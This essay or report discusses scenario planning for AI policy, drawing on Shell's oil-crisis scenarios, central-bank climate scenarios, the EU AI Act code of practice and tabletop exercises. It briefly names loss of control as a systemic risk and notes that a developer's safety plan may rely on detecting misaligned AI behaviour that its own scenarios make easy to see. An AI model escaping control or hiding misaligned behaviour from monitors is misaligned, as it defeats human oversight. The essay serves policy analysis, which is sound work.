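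The same history supports the opposite conclusion at least as well. If governments do nothing when AI crosses a remarkable threshold, one reason may be that nobody had promised to act. A reasonable compromise is to make the review automatic and leave the response open. When the sign appears, a named official would have 60 days to publish either a change of policy or the reasons for keeping the current one.

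Different policies also need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues would base safety measures on the capabilities AI systems demonstrate before release, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Help for displaced workers can wait until AI affects jobs and wages, provided the government has built the programmes beforehand. Support for research should continue whether or not any of these signs appear.

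Forecasts are useful here even when nobody trusts the dates. Sarma and colleagues suggest using them as defence planners use contingencies. A planner can prepare for an early arrival date without first settling how likely it is.

Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate, is the best-known case of a forecast changing what it describes. The chip industry adopted it as a shared schedule, and Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies believed they would fall behind if they didn't keep up. A forecast that human-level AI will arrive early can attract money and talent that bring the date forward. A government that reads a vivid account of losing an AI race may start racing, so planners should ask what the intended readers of each scenario are likely to do after reading it.

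### Shell in the 1970s

Shell is the standard example of scenarios that helped. *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985), by Pierre Wack, the head of Shell's scenario team, is the most detailed account and describes a good deal of failure.

Wack's team first gave Shell's top managers four scenarios that combined obvious uncertainties, such as economic growth and the taxes that oil-producing countries would charge. Each was internally consistent, and together they covered a wide range, but the managers could do nothing with them. The managers were used to risk, since they regularly bet millions on drilling, but they had geological theory to guide those bets. The scenarios presented uncertainties without any similar guide to judging them.

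The team then studied what each oil-producing country wanted. It found that no country had both large reserves and a great need for the money. Saudi Arabia, for example, had enormous reserves but would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had good reason to leave oil in the ground. A supply crisis now looked close to inevitable, and only its timing and the world's response were uncertain.

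In September 1972, the team presented six new scenarios. Three explored an oil supply disruption, set in 1975. The other three showed what would have to happen to avoid it. One of these, the "three-miracles" scenario, required huge discoveries in every oil region at once, producers happy to use up their reserves, and no war or accident in a world without spare capacity. Managers who had expected business as usual could now see how much they were assuming.

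Shell's managers found the scenario presentations interesting, but most didn't act on them. Wack estimates that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were really preparing for a disruption in the following months. He concluded that good scenarios have to change how managers see the world, and he redesigned the next set around the managers' main worries. For instance, the team told refiners and marketers that they were about to become a low-growth industry.

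The 1973 set also included two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or 15 years late. The team didn't believe in either, but used them to measure how much Shell would regret preparing for a shock that took that long to arrive. A new oil facility took roughly five years to bring into service and 15 to pay off.

The crisis came in October 1973, about two years earlier than the 1972 scenarios had assumed. Wack writes that the event itself convinced any managers who still had doubts, so it is unclear how much the scenarios achieved on their own. Shell may have adapted faster afterwards because its managers already had a shared picture of what was happening. Wack believed this, but he had led the project and was writing more than a decade later. Comparing the refineries and tankers that Shell and its rivals ordered before the embargo would give better evidence.

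Later accounts differ on what the scenarios were for. strategy+business credits them with warning Shell's directors of the 1973 and 1979 oil shocks, the 1986 oil price collapse and the fall of the Soviet Union. Harvard Business Review (2013) holds that Shell's method was never really about predicting the future. The second view fits Wack's account better, since his team anticipated the kind of crisis but got the year wrong. The scenarios may also have been meant to persuade. Oil producers and environmental thinkers were describing oil as a limited resource, and Shell could respond by depicting a market full of innovation.

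### Central banks and a retracted study

The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, has published climate scenarios since 2020. They give banks a common set of futures for testing loans and investments. In 2021, the Bank of England used scenarios based on them to test the largest British banks and insurers, though it said it wouldn't use the results to set how much capital each had to hold.

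Critics first complained that the estimated damage from warming was too small. In *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios*, Trust, Joshi and colleagues (2023) argued that the models financial institutions used omitted tipping points and other severe effects, so even a very hot world appeared to do the economy only mild harm. A bank that trusted such results could conclude that it faced little risk.

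In November 2024, the NGFS switched to much higher estimates of economic damage, based on *The economic commitment of climate change* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2024). That study, published in Nature, put average income around 2050 at 19% below what it would be without climate change, whatever happened to emissions. Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang showed in 2025 that leaving out faulty data from one country, Uzbekistan, cut the projected loss for 2100 under high emissions from 62% to 23%. Kotz and his co-authors retracted the study in December 2025. Their corrected estimate for mid-century was 17%, with a wider range of uncertainty.

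The error mattered more because so many institutions used the same scenarios. A common set lets a supervisor compare banks, but a mistake in it affects all of them. The damage estimate affected every scenario in the 2024 version, so a bank couldn't protect itself by testing its loans against more scenarios. But it could have repeated the test with an older or lower estimate and checked whether its decision changed.

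Anyone who puts harm figures into AI scenarios should expect similar trouble, because the evidence for those figures is weaker. The figures should be easy to replace without rewriting the storylines, and a decision that depends on them should be tested against at least two independent estimates.

### Do scenarios improve decisions?

Two sets of experiments help with this question, which we can't answer from stories about Shell. In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (2013), Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf gave management students a strategic decision and varied the planning method the students used. They measured the framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when someone describes the same options as gains instead of losses. Students who worked through a scenario process showed less of this bias, and their decisions scored better on the study's measure of quality.

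In *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions* (2015), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues asked experienced transport specialists to judge long-term investments in freight infrastructure before and after considering them in scenarios. The specialists became keener on an investment after a scenario in which it was useful, and less keen after one in which it wasn't. Using several scenarios moved them towards more flexible investments but didn't reliably make them less confident, which advocates of the method might have hoped for.

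Neither study could measure whether the decisions turned out well, because that would take decades. They show that scenarios change judgements, and some of the changes look like improvements. The transport result is also a warning, because if experts' opinions follow the scenario they are shown, whoever chooses the scenarios has considerable influence over the verdict.

### What the EU asks of AI developers

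The European Union has made scenarios part of how it regulates the most capable AI models. Its AI Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect society as a whole. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to do this. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial website, reproduces the final text. For each systemic risk they identify, companies that sign must develop "appropriate systemic risk scenarios, including regarding the number and level of detail" (Measure 2.2).

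The developer therefore decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them. But it has to base its risk modelling on them, estimate how likely and severe the harm is, and decide whether the risk is acceptable before going ahead.

The code also requires the developer to list, in its report to the EU's AI Office, the foreseeable conditions under which its safety case would no longer hold. These conditions are close to warning signs, because the developer must update the report if one occurs. For its most capable models, it generally has to update it every six months even if none occurs.

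Signing the code is voluntary, and following it doesn't conclusively prove compliance with the Act. But the Act is binding, and the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, the Commission can demand documents, get access to models, order changes, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission reports that most of the relevant developers have signed, and Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among them. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the scenario requirement, and Meta didn't sign at all.

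Outsiders will see little of the scenarios, since the AI Office receives the full reports and the code asks developers to publish only summaries, where necessary. METR has published a template with example scenarios that developers can adapt, though it doesn't show what any company has told the regulator. For cyber offence, the template pairs its scenarios with an unacceptable level of risk, which a model reaches when it can carry out sophisticated attacks by itself.

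The code's scenarios are narrower than those in a scenario set and closer to threat models, because they describe how a particular model could cause harm. Every signatory must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The production web fits this scheme poorly, because no single model causes it. A developer could also write several cyberattack scenarios that all assume the same competitors, defences and helpful government. Its safety case might then fail because of an assumption that none of the scenarios varied.

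### Stress tests and tabletop exercises

GO-Science advises officials in UK departments to test a policy in all five of its scenarios, note where it fails, and look for changes that would help in more than one. They can then add shocks of three kinds: a policy that should work but fails, a trend that should continue but stops, and an event that nobody expected. In one shock that GO-Science suggests, the safety checks agreed by governments and AI companies fail because nobody can test a general-purpose system in every use. The more hopeful AI scenarios all seem to rely on testing, and this shock is a good way to expose that reliance.

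The Department of Health and Social Care has tried the method. It decided that highly capable AI was a safe assumption, so it kept the three scenarios in which progress continues or accelerates and extended them further into the future. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector to check whether the extended scenarios were credible.

The department reasoned that its real question is how the health system will use and govern advanced AI, whether or not it builds the technology itself. But without either of the slower scenarios, the set can't reveal which plans would fail if AI disappoints. A hospital plan that relied on AI to make up for a shortage of nurses would never be tested against the most obvious threat to it, which is that the AI falls short. The department also left out "Open Frontier", in which malicious use is hard to guard against, even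 though hackers often target hospitals. The published case study explains how the department adapted the scenarios but doesn't name a policy that changed as a result.

In a tabletop exercise, people play officials or companies and make decisions as a scenario unfolds. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran one in June 2024 on a security incident involving AI, with more than 50 experts from government and industry. A second followed that autumn, and the agency drew on both for a guide to sharing information about such incidents, published in January 2025. An exercise like this can show that two organisations each expect the other to raise the alarm, which a table of scores would not show.

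Exercises can also explore longer stories. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which teams play governments and AI companies. The paper stresses how destabilising races can be and how much depends on international cooperation. The players weren't real heads of government, and the designers wrote the rules, so repeated races in the game are weak evidence that real governments would race. The game is more useful for showing which decisions players find hardest when time is short.

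### Who should own a common set

GO-Science wants its scenarios to be a shared baseline for the whole of government. AI developers and regulators would also benefit from a common set. If every company tested its safety plan against the same set, a regulator could see which plans failed in which scenarios, and no company could leave out a difficult one.

Developers have good reasons to take part. They know more than anyone else about what their systems can do and how much of their research AI already performs. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* recommends that they use scenario analysis and says they need procedures to ensure the results affect decisions. A company that receives its scenarios from outside may treat them as paperwork, as Shell's managers set aside scenarios that didn't address their worries.

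But a company that writes its own test has an incentive to write one it can pass. Sarma and colleagues describe similar problems with benchmarks. OpenAI paid for a mathematics test called FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions, which the contributing mathematicians didn't know at first. Meta entered a public ranking with a specially tuned version of one of its models that differed substantially from the version it released. Scenarios are even easier to skew than benchmarks, because nobody can mark the answers. A developer whose plan relies on spotting misaligned behaviour could write scenarios in which the behaviour is visible.

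Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and want universities, charities, governments and international partnerships to share the work of checking forecasts. The same arrangement would suit scenarios. A government shouldn't own the set alone, because it may prefer to leave out futures in which its agencies misuse AI or its policies cause the disaster. The NGFS's experience shows the risk of having only one version of the numbers.

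In most bank stress tests, the supervisor writes the scenario and each bank calculates its own losses. A similar division of labour could work for AI. An independent body could publish a short common set of scenarios, and each developer could add others that reflect its private knowledge, then report how its safety plan would perform in all of them. Outside critics could then add the scenario in which they think that plan is most likely to fail. The developer should also have to describe at least one scenario in which its plan fails. If it can't find one, the regulator should question whether the scenarios are adequate before trusting the plan.
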